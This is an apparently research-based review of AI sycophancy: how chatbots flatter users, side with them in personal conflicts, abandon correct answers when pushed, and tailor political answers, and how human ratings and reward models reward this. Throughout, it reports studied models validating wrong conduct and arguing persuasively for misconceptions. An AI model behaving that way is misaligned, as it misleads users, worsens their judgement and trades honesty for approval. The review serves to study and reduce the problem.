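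*Validating the user's conduct* is harder to judge. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, quote a person who found no bins in a park, left their rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". A human replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. Most people would probably side with the human, but the question has no factual answer.

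*Praising the user or their work* has no right answer either, but a chatbot's praise can be inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. Claude 2 called an argument about the colour of the sun strong when the user said they liked it, but said the same argument had "a flawed premise" when the user said they disliked it.

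A chatbot can contradict a user's statement and still validate the user's conduct, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you". A test that counts only agreement with stated claims would miss this validation.

In tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of factual questions after the "Are you sure?" message, and Claude 1.3 did so on 86%. They switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Those models are now obsolete, but more recent research found the same behavior in others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, from the raw pretrained model to the released one. The raw models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every version with further training did so at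 least some of the time. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

### Agreement and truthfulness in preference data

Sharma and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence on whether human ratings reward this behaviour. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data that Anthropic had used in training. It compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful, concise, polite and assertive they were and how well they matched the user's views. The researchers then used a logistic regression, like the one behind style control but without model strengths, to estimate how strongly each feature predicted people's choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained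 on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A gain of that size, from 50% to 56% in otherwise equal comparisons, is about what one standard deviation of extra length added in Arena votes. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so telling users what they already believed could partly offset the disadvantage of being untrue.

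However, the label for agreement is broad. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If someone asks for a dinner recipe and mentions that they dislike fish, a recipe without fish scores higher on this feature and is also the better answer. Some of the weight on agreement must come from cases like this, which nobody would call sycophancy.

The regression may also underestimate the weight of truthfulness. GPT-4 could judge whether an answer matched the user's views from the conversation alone, but judging whether the answer was true required knowledge of the subject. Errors in those judgments of truth would weaken the measured link between truthfulness and people's choices. The regression is therefore better evidence that agreement affects those choices than that it matters as much as truth.

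### Sycophantic answers against correct ones

To see whether agreement could beat correctness, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that diamonds form from coal. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong
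- a sycophantic reply that argued persuasively for the misconception.

To make the sycophantic replies as strong as they could, they also had a model write 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They do not describe any such selection for the explained corrections, so the comparison probably favoured the false replies.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction of the misconception 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the sycophantic reply was a persuasive paragraph and the correction was a single sentence that gave no reasons. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply. On the hardest of eight difficulty levels, though, the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of misconceptions, which is only about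 15 out of 33.

Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic reply with the explained correction, which gave 1,330 human choices. Each choice of the sycophantic reply was a reversal. People also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal stake in being told they were right. They were also not allowed to look anything up, so their mistakes show how persuasive a well-written falsehood can be to someone who can't check it. Users who believe the misconception might find the sycophantic reply even more attractive, but they might also use a search engine to check it.

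Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions in their set may be true, and they call the set a proof of concept. The hardest level includes claims such as "learning music helps boost your thinking", which an informed reader might want to hear more about before choosing.

### How often models side with the user

For validation of conduct, the largest study is by Cheng and colleagues. It appeared in *Science* in March 2026, five months after their preprint, as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They began by comparing 11 models with people, using what they call the action endorsement rate:

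endorsement rate = answers that affirm the user's action / (answers that affirm it + answers that do not)

One of the study's three sets of prompts contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers, which came from the discussion site Reddit and from professional advice columnists, affirmed the user in 39% of cases. The models' average rate was "48% higher", which probably means 48 percentage points, because the paper's chart shows it as the difference from the human rate. If so, the models affirmed the user in about 87% of cases, more than twice as often as people did.

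Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had decided against the poster, so the rate at which humans sided with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The last set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, including lying and forging a signature, and the models sided with the user in 47% of them.

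Except for the Reddit posts, the rates exclude answers that took no explicit side. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. It therefore openly endorsed the user's conduct in roughly one in ten of all its answers to the harmful statements, and in most of the others it gave practical help or stayed neutral. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that models still endorsed users more than people did when endorsements were counted in other ways.

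Reddit's verdicts are an imperfect standard, and a popular comment there may be blunter than a friend would be, but judgements from paid crowdworkers led to similar conclusions. Cheng and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5, so the rates may not hold for current models.

### How people rated an AI that took their side

After comparing models with people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how users respond to the models' behavior, with a total of 2,405 people in the United States.

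In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. The community had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Half of the participants read a reply that supported them, and the other half read one that agreed with the community. One experiment also varied whether the reply had a warm or a machine-like style, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

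In the remaining experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their life, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Following hidden instructions, the chatbot treated the actions of half the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and those of the other half as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

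The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic AI. The scales ran from 1 to 7, or from 0 to 7 for trust.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
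| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. 75% of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault after a disapproving AI reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

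People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much. A warm or machine-like style also made no significant difference to that influence.

The experiments are good evidence that taking the user's side raises approval. The evidence that it worsens people's judgement is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where the community's verdict offers some standard to judge by, than for the real ones. Nobody heard the other side in the live chats about real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel they had nothing to apologise for.

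Cheng and colleagues say that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they asked people how likely they would be to use the AI again, after one reply or one conversation, and did not track whether they did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for three weeks and reports the effect described in its title. Someone who finds other people harder to talk to might return to a sycophantic chatbot more often for that reason, which ratings of single answers cannot capture.

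### Flattery compared with an ordinary answer

The disapproving AI in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. This made it harsher than any commercial product, and people may have marked it down for that. Given that harshness, the penalty looks small. Its quality rating, estimated from the published percentages, was still about 5 out of 7, only half a point below that of the chatbot that always took the user's side.

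Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a neutral version for comparison, explaining that participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Their results therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, which could be true even if people like flattering answers no more than ordinary ones.

Few participants seemed to notice that the AI was taking sides. In their written comments, 7% of those on the sycophantic AI praised it as fair or unbiased, compared with 8% of those on the disapproving one, a difference that could easily be chance. This is thin evidence that people found the two equally objective, because more than nine in ten comments did not mention the subject. It does suggest that the one-sided support was not obvious to most of the people who received it.

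Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the ordinary answer that was missing. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, three different sets of hidden instructions and compared the results with the model's normal behaviour. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first, to disagree when appropriate and to remain respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to support the user, one gently and the other even at the expense of accuracy. Standard tests show how far apart the versions were:

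| Version | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Accuracy when a user repeatedly pushed a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Normal | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with a chatbot, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them using the chatbot's feedback. Each person used only one version of the chatbot.

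Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the normal one. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the normal one on any of these measures, though with about 50 people for each version in each study, the studies could have missed a modest advantage. Still, people seem to have disliked losing the model's usual agreeableness more than they liked getting extra. The normal version was already quite sycophantic, so adding more may have had little room to improve ratings.

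The results do not show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from a separate test with factual questions, while the participants were discussing opinions and emails. They gave better ratings to versions that were less accurate on that test, but they could not have known this. The quality of their final emails was about the same across versions. However, feedback from the objective version led people to add more to their emails than feedback from the gently sycophantic version did. People who discussed policy with the objective version were also more likely to end up less confident than those who used the normal version.

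Naveed and Fain contrast their findings with an international survey by Coelho and Hale, in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. People may want a truthful assistant and still feel less satisfied after it disagrees with them. A developer who collected only ratings would learn about the dissatisfaction but not about the desire for truthfulness.

### Experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust

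Sycophancy can also reduce users' trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), María Victoria Carro had 100 people answer factual questions with the help of a chatbot. Half used a version of GPT designed to be sycophantic, and the others used standard ChatGPT. Everyone had to use the chatbot at first and could then choose whether to continue. People with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less, and they relied on it less once they had the choice.

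Carro's sample is small, but the design has two strengths that Cheng and colleagues' experiments lack. Carro compared the sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one instead of a hostile one, and recorded what people did as well as what they said. Participants made the choice within a single session, so it is weak evidence about whether people would keep using the chatbot.

Sun and Wang (2025) found that the effect of agreement on trust depends on the chatbot's manner. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 224 people talked to a chatbot that was either friendly or more reserved, and that either adapted its opinions to theirs or did not. People found the reserved chatbot more genuine and trusted it more when it adapted, but they found the friendly one less authentic and trusted it less.

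Cheng and colleagues' experiment on style gives weak evidence of the same pattern. When the reply had a machine-like style, taking the user's side raised trust in the AI's morals by 0.61 points. The estimated gain was 0.57 points smaller when the reply was warm, which would leave almost no gain. However, the margin of error around that difference extends almost to zero, and warmth did not significantly reduce the gains in rated quality or intention to return.

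### Why the results differ

One explanation is that people dislike flattery when they notice it. A warm chatbot that also changes its opinion to match the user's may seem to be trying too hard, while a cool one that agrees may seem to have considered the matter and reached the same view. The backlash against OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also suggests that flattery can become too obvious. In Arena votes, sycophantic language, as scored by Liu, had no detectable effect on which answer won. However, that score measures wording, and an answer can accept a user's version of events without complimenting them.

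People can detect sycophancy when researchers ask them to look for it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. Participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on the scale than chatbots designed not to be. The gap was very large for agreement and fawning, and much smaller for excitement. Correlations between scores on the scale and people's intention to use a chatbot ranged from −0.23 to 0.32. Some traits that make a chatbot seem sycophantic may therefore attract users while others put them off, in which case an experiment's result would depend on which traits its chatbot displayed.

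The task probably matters too. Carro's participants were given factual questions and could check the chatbot's answers, so they had reason to doubt a chatbot that endorsed their mistakes. Even on such tasks, people don't always notice sycophancy. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept people from correcting their misconceptions about a technical problem.

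Personal advice gives users much less to check. If a chatbot tells someone they were right to exclude a friend from a party, they can't look up whether that is correct, and the friend isn't there to object. If the friendship then cools, the person may never connect this with the advice, and may remember the conversation as helpful.

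## Answers that match the user's political and moral views

A chatbot can also please users by taking their side in politics. In experiments, Americans rated answers that argued against their position much lower than answers that argued for it, but they rated balanced answers almost as highly as those that agreed with them. It is less clear whether people also think answers that agree with them are more accurate, because most of the studies asked about approval, quality or trust, and used questions about values, which have no correct answer.

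### How Republicans and Democrats rated the same models

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Participants compared anonymous answers head to head and made 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

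On 18 of the 30 questions, participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies. Democrats saw a weaker slant towards their own side in the models of seven, so party loyalty can't explain all of the perceived slant. Participants thought OpenAI's models were the most slanted, four times as much as Google's.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about the research, Hall compares these judgements with ratings of quality. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers that leaned their own way higher than the other party did. But both parties and independents rated answers that seemed unslanted highest. Hall concludes that Americans mostly want neutral answers, not ones that echo their views.

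The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants decided which answers were slanted. They may have called an answer slanted because they disliked it, or fair because they agreed with it. Answers judged unslanted would then get high ratings even from people who reward agreement.

Westwood and colleagues also told models to be neutral, which is a better test because it changes the answers themselves. An Alibaba model had argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and participants thought it leaned left. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. Harrison reports that people found the neutral answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the models that wrote them.

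Republicans reported the largest drop in perceived slant and a modest rise in interest in using the models. This could reflect a preference for either neutrality or agreement, because a left-leaning answer that becomes neutral also moves closer to a typical Republican's view. Higher ratings from Democrats would be stronger evidence of a preference for neutrality, since the same change moves the answer away from their views.

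### When preferring the congenial answer is an error

Two people can agree on all the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to keep it, because they differ on which values matter most. An opponent of executions who prefers the answer that argues for abolition has made no factual mistake, unless they also accept a false claim in it, for example about deterrence.

Some political disputes are about facts with a known answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the question of whether to favour carbon taxes with that of whether climate change is occurring. It is occurring, so anyone who prefers an answer that denies it has chosen a wrong answer over a right one. A balanced answer would also be wrong. Hall's essay describes how Google's Gemini, asked in 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more,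 left it to each individual to decide.

A user may also ask for the best case for one side. Suppose a student who supports school vouchers has to oppose them in a debate and asks a chatbot for the strongest arguments against them. The student needs a one-sided answer, so marking it down for opposing vouchers would misjudge how well it did the task. If the student had asked for the case in favour, it would be right to prefer an answer that agreed with the student's views over a balanced one.

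These cases need different tests. For values, researchers can only measure how much agreeing with the user raises an answer's ratings. For facts, they can count how often people prefer a wrong answer that fits their views to a correct one that doesn't. For one-sided requests, they could ask a model for the best case on each side and see whether supporters and opponents pick the same arguments as the strongest. None of the experiments described here does that. Researchers can't separate the cases using Arena's released votes either, because the data include no information about voters' politics.

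### One-sided and balanced answers about values

Stray and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on values. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion and gun control, and took prompts from Reddit posts. For each prompt they collected default answers from five models and had GPT-5.4 write three more, two that each argued one side and one that gave a paragraph to each side. Each of 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the five-point ratings to a 0-to-1 scale, so one step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", equals 0.25.

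| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Participants rated an answer for their own side 0.27 higher than one for the other side, slightly more than a full step on the rating scale, but only 0.06 higher than a balanced answer. When they rated fairness instead of approval, the balanced answer lost 2% or less. Similarly, in the experiments on flattery, people penalised disagreement more than they rewarded extra agreement.

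The difference was larger than average in some groups. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". People who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong may object to hearing the other side at all, which would explain the abortion result. But the study grouped people by their position on each issue and did not measure their broader moral outlook.

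These figures also suggest when a partisan answer would get higher ratings than a balanced one. If everyone gets the same answer and a share p of raters is on the liberal side, the liberal answer averages 0.75p + 0.47(1 − p) and the balanced one 0.69p + 0.68(1 − p). These averages are equal when p is about 0.78, and the calculation for the conservative answer gives the same threshold. With a more mixed audience, the balanced answer gets higher average approval. A chatbot that can guess each user's politics could avoid this trade-off by giving each user the answer that fits their views.

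Smaller studies have found broadly similar results. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), trust was lowest for a chatbot that opposed people's views (4.56), higher for one that reinforced them (5.17) and highest for a balanced one (5.49). The balanced and reinforcing groups each had fewer than 20 people, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) cites research by Eder and colleagues in which users put more trust in models aligned with their opinions.

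These findings don't show that people think answers that match their views are more accurate. Stray and colleagues asked about approval, bias, fairness, trust and several other things, but not accuracy. The ratings correlated strongly, so accuracy ratings might have followed the same pattern.

### Fact checks from a congenial chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found a different result for disputed facts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, they had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, then check each one with a chatbot and rate it again. The study used two chatbots, both running GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and answered from a liberal perspective, and the other searched right-leaning sites and answered from a conservative one. Participants saw examples of each chatbot's sources, such as *The Guardian* or Fox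 News.

In the first study, every participant used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 on a five-point scale, and when it correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, a difference that He and colleagues call negligible. They found no such effect for false headlines. Politics mattered most when a chatbot confirmed a true headline that went against the participant's views. Trust then rose less if the chatbot seemed far from those views than if it seemed more moderate.

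Participants also believed the chatbot's wrong verdicts. When it called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96, about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Misplaced trust in the chatbot therefore misled people more than partisanship did.

In the second study, people picked a chatbot. Most liberals (89%) and moderates (75%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one. Across the two studies, the left-leaning chatbot labelled 88 to 91% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80 to 86%, but participants did not know this when they chose.

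Most people therefore preferred a fact-checker that suited their politics, although those who had to use one that didn't believed it nearly as much. However, He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines, not approval of each answer, and someone can accept an unwelcome correction but still click thumbs-down.

### Partisan sorting between chatbots

People also choose between real AI systems along party lines. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Participants judged answers from four systems and later picked one to use in a task that paid them for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in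 the paid one.

The researchers showed some participants the systems' brand names and others neutral labels. Overall, 71% returned to a system they had preferred earlier. Törnberg and colleagues' derived figures imply about 77% with brand names and 65% without them. Random choice among the four systems would give 25%. Names seem to strengthen loyalty, but people also return to systems they cannot identify. It would be more useful to know whether the gap between the parties persists without names, but the published gaps of 10.3 and 19.9 points do not show this.

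Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found in preliminary work, cited by He and colleagues, that Republicans on the social network X tended to ask Grok, rather than the more neutral Perplexity, for fact checks.

The sorting in the experiment is still moderate. With two systems and parties of equal size, a 20-point gap would make each system's audience about 60% from one party. A partisan answer would overtake a balanced one only at 78%, although the threshold is probably lower on issues such as abortion.

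### Motivated reasoning or prior belief?

People may favour answers that match their views because they want them to be true. This is *motivated reasoning*, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they prefer. Or they may be trying to be accurate and using what they already believe to judge the source. These explanations are easy to confuse. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), for instance, counts interpreting information to fit prior beliefs as a form of motivated reasoning.

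It can be reasonable to doubt a source that contradicts you. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the chatbot denies the claim, the reader has reason to lower their estimate of the chance that it is reliable from 50% to about 26%.

1. A reliable chatbot would deny it 18% of the time: 0.9 × 0.1, if the claim is true and the chatbot errs, plus 0.1 × 0.9, if the claim is false and the chatbot is right.
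2. A useless chatbot would deny it 50% of the time.
3. The chance that the chatbot is reliable therefore falls from 50% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50), or 26%.

If the chatbot had confirmed the claim, that chance would have risen to 62%. A reader who was 90% sure the claim was false would reach the opposite conclusions. Two people with different politics can therefore rate the same answer very differently even if both reason well. The first reader should also become less sure of the claim, dropping from 90% to 79%, so a reader can learn from a source while trusting it less.

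Whether users engage in motivated reasoning or judge answers by their prior beliefs, their ratings reward agreement, and a correct answer that contradicts a common belief loses approval. But the two explanations predict different ratings when a user's hopes and beliefs differ. A voter who expects their candidate to lose would mark down a chatbot that forecasts defeat if they were engaged in motivated reasoning, but would find the forecast credible if they were judging by prior belief. Paying users for accuracy should also weaken motivated reasoning, but have little effect on those who were already trying to be accurate.

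The approval and slant studies cannot distinguish between the explanations, because they asked about values and did not measure how sure people were of any fact. He and colleagues recorded trust in each headline beforehand, so researchers could use their data to compare people who began with equal trust but different politics, though the published analysis does not do this. Still, people moved a long way towards verdicts from uncongenial chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with strong motivated reasoning.

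The experiment that paid participants for accuracy comes closer to a direct test. If comfort were the only reason people chose systems that matched their views, payment should have narrowed the gap between the parties, but the gap was wider in the paid task. This suggests that participants believed the matching system was more accurate. However, the payment may have been too small to matter, and participants had seen more of the systems' answers by the time they reached the paid task. Motivated reasoning could also have produced their belief that the matching system was more accurate.

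Two other experiments show that beliefs about the source affect trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers led some people to see a model as politically biased. Those given the stronger version of this treatment rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot claimed to support either the user's party or the other party, then agreed or disagreed with the user. People trusted AI less after a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them than after it agreed, but they also trusted it less after a chatbot from the other party agreed. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and users may simply have found a partisan who broke with their party unconvincing.

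## When user ratings track correctness

Confidence, flattery and agreement with a rater's politics can raise an answer's ratings, but a wrong answer with these advantages still loses the vote if enough raters notice the error. The number needed depends on how strongly the answer appeals to the other raters.

### How many raters need to notice an error

A small model, meant only as an illustration, makes this concrete. A rater compares a right answer with a wrong but more appealing one. With probability q, the rater notices the error and votes for the right answer. Otherwise the rater goes by appeal, and the wrong answer wins with probability p. The wrong answer's overall share of the vote is therefore (1 − q)p, which is more than half only if

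q < 1 − 1/(2p)

| Wrong answer's share among raters who miss the error (p) | Share of raters who must notice to prevent a wrong majority | Wrong answer's overall share if 20% notice |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 11% | 45% |
| 60% | 17% | 48% |
| 70% | 29% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% |

An answer with one standard deviation of extra length wins 56% of Arena votes, the figure in the first row. If a wrong answer has no greater advantage than that, the right answer wins most votes once one rater in nine notices the error. Modest error detection is therefore enough to keep wrong answers from winning on average, although they can still get 45% of the votes.

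It does not prevent them on questions that almost nobody can check. Suppose p is 60%, and half the raters notice the error on four questions out of five, but nobody notices it on the fifth. Wrong answers get 36% of all votes, so a leaderboard that pools the votes still favours the more accurate model. But on the fifth question, the wrong answer wins with 60% of the votes. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it could learn to prefer wrong answers to such questions.

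The model leaves out false alarms, in which a rater wrongly suspects the right answer. It also treats q and p as independent, which they probably aren't. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported factual errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers but at only 9% of that rate in assertive ones. If we treat these figures as rough detection rates, 57% is high enough to keep the right answer ahead whatever the value of p, but 9% is too low even for p = 56%. An assertive tone may therefore gain votes both by appealing to raters and by making errors harder for them to notice.

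### Expertise and time

The best test of error detection in pairwise votes varied errors and length separately. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the versions that did not follow instructions. The 12 versions included correct answers, answers with factual errors and answers with spelling or grammar mistakes, each type at lengths of about 100 and 50 words. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

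On Amazon's crowdwork site, 377 Americans compared the versions in pairs. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The ratings use the same scale as Arena scores:

| Version | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
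| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which implies that the wrong answer would win 58% of votes. The graduates instead rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, so the right answer would win 69%.

Both groups liked length about equally. Averaged over the four versions in the table, doubling the length was worth about 105 points to the crowdworkers and 97 to the graduates. But several major errors cost an answer only about 50 points with the crowdworkers, compared with 234 with the graduates. (Wu and Aji describe the graduates as the judges least biased towards long answers, but these ratings don't show it.)

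The small model fits these results quite well. When both answers were correct, the long one would win 67% of the crowdworkers' votes, so p is 67% and at least 25% of the crowdworkers would have to notice the errors. The long wrong answer's 58% share implies that only about 13% did. The same calculation for the graduates gives a detection rate of 54%, twice the 27% they needed.

To test whether the crowdworkers had noticed the errors but not cared, Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. The crowdworkers' accuracy ratings were almost the same for short answers with major errors (955) as for short correct ones (963), so most of them had probably missed the errors.

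Why the graduates did better is less clear. The questions needed no special knowledge, and a master's degree does not make someone an expert in stress or any other subject. The graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowdworkers could submit an answer after 20 seconds, so care and time may have mattered more than education. The graduates' ratings are also imprecise, because 200 comparisons across 66 possible pairs of versions is only about three per pair.

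An AI judge may notice an answer's errors and still prefer that answer. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and Wu and Aji found that it sometimes identified the errors in a long answer but still preferred it to the short correct one.

### Ways to check an answer

Raters without expertise can still check an answer by running a program or opening a source. The programmers in Kabir's Stack Overflow study, who could do both, recognised 61% of the incorrect answers. In the small model, that rate would be enough for a wrong answer to lose even if every rater who missed the error preferred it. But raters don't necessarily check when they can. Hosking's crowdworkers were told to check facts online and still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

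People seem to penalise faults in cited answers that they can see without leaving the page. Hou and colleagues examined votes on ResearchQA, a collection of research questions. An answer was less likely to win if its in-text citations did not match its reference list, which a reader can check by scrolling down. Such a mismatch can occur, for instance, when the model invents a citation.

Voters seem to overlook faults that take more effort to find. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found that the quality ratings of the news outlets an answer cited had no significant effect on votes. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, and a voter usually has to open the cited page to tell them apart. But the researchers who voted on *SciArena* preferred supporting citations, perhaps because specialists can often tell from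 a title whether a paper is relevant.

Search Arena's voters did respond to the kind of site an answer cited, which they could see from the link. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers citing technical sites, community blogs and social media won slightly more often, and answers citing Wikipedia slightly less often. These preferences may have been reasonable. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found Wikipedia articles that were too broad or too old for the question. In one case, a user asked about sports news, and the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

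### A stake in the outcome

In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke argues that leaderboard visitors who vote out of curiosity reward long, chatty answers because they lose nothing by choosing the wrong one. Someone debugging a program, by contrast, will end up using whichever model fixes it fastest, however plain its style. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, which many people considered the best available for most of 2024 although they did poorly on the leaderboard.

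Goedecke offers no data, and his example has other explanations. Programmers may have liked Claude for its code while other voters judged it on other tasks. A programmer who is debugging also has a stake in the answer and can test it by running the program. In the experiments with film questions, people had a stake but no such test, and small payments for accuracy made little difference.

Goedecke also argues that people can no longer tell which of two strong models is better. He asked Arena about the policies of Lord Cornwallis, who governed British India in the late 18th century, and got two detailed answers that agreed on the facts but differed in emphasis, and he could not say which was better. If he is right, q falls as models improve, because the obvious errors disappear first.

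As models improve, wrong answers could still win a smaller share of all votes, even if the remaining errors are harder to notice. Suppose exactly one answer is right in 30% of comparisons, half of raters notice the error, and the rest choose the wrong answer with probability p = 60%. Wrong answers then beat right ones in 9% of all votes. If better models reduce the share of such comparisons to 10% but only 5% of raters notice the remaining errors, the figure falls to about 6%. Within those comparisons, however, the wrong answer's share of votes rises from 30% to 57%, so the votes would no longer help a developer find the errors that remain.

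### Having to give reasons

A rater who has to explain a choice might read more carefully. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to role-play. Fifteen models each played a character in a social situation, such as a meeting between two former colleagues whose careers have diverged. Trained, paid annotators compared the replies and had to explain in concrete detail what was good or bad about each. The guidelines ruled out vague comments such as "more thorough" or "clearer". At least three annotators judged every pair, and the researchers discarded the work of any annotator who failed more than a quarter of the quality checks in a batch.

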